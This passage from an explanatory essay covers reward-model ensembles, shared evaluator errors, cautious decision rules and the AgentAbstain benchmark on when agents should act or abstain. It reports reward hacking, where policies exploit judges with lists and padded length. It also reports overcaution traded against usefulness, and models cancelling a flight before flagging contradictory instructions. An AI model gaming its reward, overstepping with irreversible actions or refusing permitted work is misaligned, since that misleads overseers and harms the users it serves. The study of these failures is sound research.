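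The experiment counted how often a robot entered lava, but did not measure how much usefulness the robot lost by being cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this loss. Like the maximin agent that kept off red ground, the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as carefully as lava. They expect the main remedy to be follow-up questions to the designer. That works for lava because Alice could recognize it if somebody showed it to her.

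### When every reward model makes the same mistake

Training pushes language models, too, towards responses unlike those people compared. A common defence is to train several reward models and score each response cautiously. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) introduced two rules for doing this. One uses the lowest score in the ensemble, and the other lowers the score when the models disagree, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025).

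Eisenstein and colleagues then tested ensembles on human comparisons and got a more mixed result. For summaries of Reddit posts, they had a model write several candidates and kept the one with the highest score. As scored by a larger reward model, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time. Choosing by the average score of five reward models raised this to 87.3% if the five shared their pretraining and to 90% if they didn't. Choosing by the lowest of the five scores generally worked less well than using the average. Most of the benefit came from having different models, and extra pessimism added little.

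The ensembles also failed in ways that no amount of pessimism could have fixed. After training with the best kind of ensemble, about half of a chatbot's answers were lists, compared with 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. Every model in the ensemble scored these changes highly, so even the lowest score was high.

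*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose five judges each give a response 8 out of 10. It may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all five may overrate it by 5. In general, the scores stay the same if we raise a response's assumed true quality and lower every judge's error by the same amount. This is the same situation as H1 and H2. A worst-case rule over the five judges doesn't help here, because it protects against disagreement among them and they all gave the same score.

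Adding judges helps only with the part of the error they don't share. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the average of J judges has an error variance of

σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

When ρ is 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 60% of a single judge's, and infinitely many would reduce it only to 50%. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

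In another test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, and one answer to each was chosen by combining scores from five judges. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer 10% of the time. Ranking answers by their lowest score instead gave 10.8%, which is not a meaningful difference. Using all five judges gave correct answers about three percentage points more often than using one judge did on average, and overrated the chosen answers less. The model rarely produced correct answers, so this is weak evidence about stronger systems, but it agrees with the earlier finding that having several judges matters more than the rule for combining their scores.

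Exposing the shared error requires an outside check on quality, and good checks are scarce. Checking is easy in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. Afrin and Shihab used two separate reward models as checks and found that the correlation between them was 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) lowers a reward when the value estimates in an ensemble disagree or when human annotators do. In simulated tasks, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% and performed competitively where the reward was correct. The method assumes that the reward is most wrong where disagreement is greatest. The overnight evaluators all read the same morning report, so they might agree perfectly, and the method would then discount nothing.

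### Knowing when not to act

To be usable, a cautious agent must stop in the right cases and carry on in the others. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of office-style tasks in simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, such as an ambiguous instruction or a conflict between two records, so that the agent should do one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets half the tasks right but never both tasks in a pair.

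The test covered 17 language models, none of them now the newest of their kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models did the job correctly in 80.6% of the cases where they should have acted, and held back in 59.1% of the cases where they should have. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Gemini 3 Flash was at the other extreme, at 43.6% for holding back and 91.7% for acting. Across models and types of task, better restraint went with worse performance on the ordinary jobs, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so an agent can evidently gain a good deal of restraint without losing much usefulness.

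Caution was most needed in tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email, but the models held back correctly in 58.5% of these, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only involved reading and reporting. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Tasks with missing, ambiguous or conflicting information were harder (an average pair score of 40%) than those where a tool was missing or broken (61%).

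Missing information is an easier problem than indistinguishable rewards, because somebody knows which flight the traveller wants and the benchmark always includes a sign that something is wrong. If the two versions of a task looked identical to the agent, it would have to act with the same probability x in both, and it would get both right with probability x(1 − x), which is at most 25%. The overnight agent faces such a pair, a night when H1 is true and a night when H2 is true, and neither better recognition nor asking can help it.

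### When caution is worth its price

How much usefulness to give up for caution depends partly on how bad the worst outcome could be. Brown and colleagues give the example of a car that sees an unknown object on the road, which should slow down or change lanes, while a vacuum cleaner that meets an unknown pattern on the floor can mostly carry on.

An agent that averages over the candidate reward functions already accounts for the large losses it knows about. Suppose A does damage under H2, giving a reward of −L instead of 0. The agent switches from A to C once L exceeds 5 if the odds are even, or 3,925 if H2 has a probability of only 1%. Maximin rejects A in both cases, even if L is 0. Its extra caution is worth the lost reward when the designer doubts the 1% estimate or suspects that the list of candidates leaves out a loss of this size.

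The quality of the fallback matters just as much. If the overnight agent could choose only between A and a safe option worth 45 under both hypotheses, playing safe would give up 5 on average at even odds. If the safe option were worth only 5, playing safe would give up 45. Following a cautious rule sacrifices little usefulness when a competent person or a well-tested routine can take over, but a lot when the alternative is to leave the job undone. Doing nothing can also be unsafe. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car so cautious that it never merges onto a busy highway.

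Irreversible losses justify more caution because nobody can correct them. But a reversible loss can last just as long if nobody finds out about it. If H2 is true and the agent takes A, the owners could switch to B at any time, but the morning reports give them no reason to. When feedback can't separate the hypotheses, a designer should ask whether anyone would notice the harm as well as whether anyone could undo it.

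The minimax-regret agent's coin tosses average out over many nights, but the uncertainty about H1 and H2 does not, because the same hypothesis is true every night. An agent that always takes A for 1,000 nights ends with either 100,000 or nothing.

The case for averaging is much stronger when an owner has 1,000 different jobs, each with its own pair of hypotheses and an independent 50% chance of being like H1. Taking A every time then beats taking D every time if at least 451 of the jobs turn out like H1, which is almost certain. A thousand copies of one agent don't reduce the risk in this way if they share a reward model and do the same kind of job, because they are all right or wrong together.
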